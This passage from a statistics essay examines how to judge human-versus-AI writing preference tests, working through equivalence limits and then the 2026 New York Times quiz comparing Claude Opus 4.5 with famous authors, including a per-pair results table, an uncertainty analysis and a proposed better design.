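The limits should come from the decision at hand. If AI answers are free and available at midnight, a tutoring service might accept a share of 45% or even 40%. A service that gives advice on drug doses might accept no loss at all, and it would be foolish to rely on preference votes for that decision. Another guide is how much human experts differ. Raters clearly preferred one of the two professional translations of the same Chinese articles, so a 2-point difference between a machine and one professional could disappear if the machine were compared with a different professional.

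Researchers have to fix the equivalence limits, and ideally publish them, before seeing the data, because afterwards they could always find limits just wide enough to show equivalence. In a huge study, a share of 50.5% can be significantly different from 50% and still easily pass the equivalence test.

### 86,000 readers, five pairs

In March 2026 the *New York Times* published a quiz with five pairs of short passages. Each pair had one passage by a well-known author and one by Claude Opus 4.5, which was given the author's passage and told to write its own version in its own voice. SmarterX's *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors* reports that more than 86,000 people took the quiz and that 54% preferred the AI passages. That is a margin of +8, or 28 Elo points.

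*[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, a critical essay about the quiz, lists the results for each pair.

| Human passage | AI share |
|---|---|
| Cormac McCarthy, *Blood Meridian* | 50% |
| Ursula K. Le Guin, *A Wizard of Earthsea* | 49% |
| Carl Sagan, *The Demon-Haunted World* | 65% |
| Hilary Mantel, *Wolf Hall* | 44% |
| Elizabeth Bishop, "The Fish" | 48% |

These figures average 51.2%, not 54%. The counts may come from different days, or the 54% may be the share of people who picked the AI passage at least three times out of five. If each reader's choices were independent, that share would be about 52%, which would explain only part of the difference.

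With 86,000 readers, the margin of error on a share is about a third of a point. The quiz therefore tells us very precisely what these readers chose. (They chose to take the quiz, so they needn't resemble other readers.)

We can infer almost nothing about AI prose in general from this margin. The AI share has a standard deviation of 8 points across the five pairs. If we treat the pairs as a random sample of passages, the 95% interval for the average AI share runs from about 41% to 61%. Without the Sagan pair, the average falls to 47.8%, which favors the human authors. Another million readers would not reduce this uncertainty, because they would be reading the same five pairs.

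Even that is generous, because nobody chose the passages at random. They are famous, a few sentences long and cut from longer works. The two passages in a pair can also differ in subject. McCarthy's is about war and Claude's version is about a church without a roof, so readers may have preferred one subject to the other. Blockchain News' *NYT Blind Test Finds 54% Prefer AI Writing Over Human* described the result as a preference for AI articles over the work of human journalists, which the quiz didn't test.

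Readers also knew that an AI had written one passage in each pair. Read argues in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* that people decide which passage sounds human and then prefer it, so such quizzes mostly measure how well readers' rules of thumb for spotting AI work. That would explain a lot, but readers may also have liked a passage first and then guessed that a human wrote it, and the published shares can't distinguish the two explanations.

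A better quiz could use more passages and collect far fewer choices. If passages vary as much as these five did, 30 pairs with 300 readers each would reduce the uncertainty due to the selection of passages to about 3 points either way. That would take 9,000 choices, around 2% of the number the *Times* would have collected if everyone had finished.
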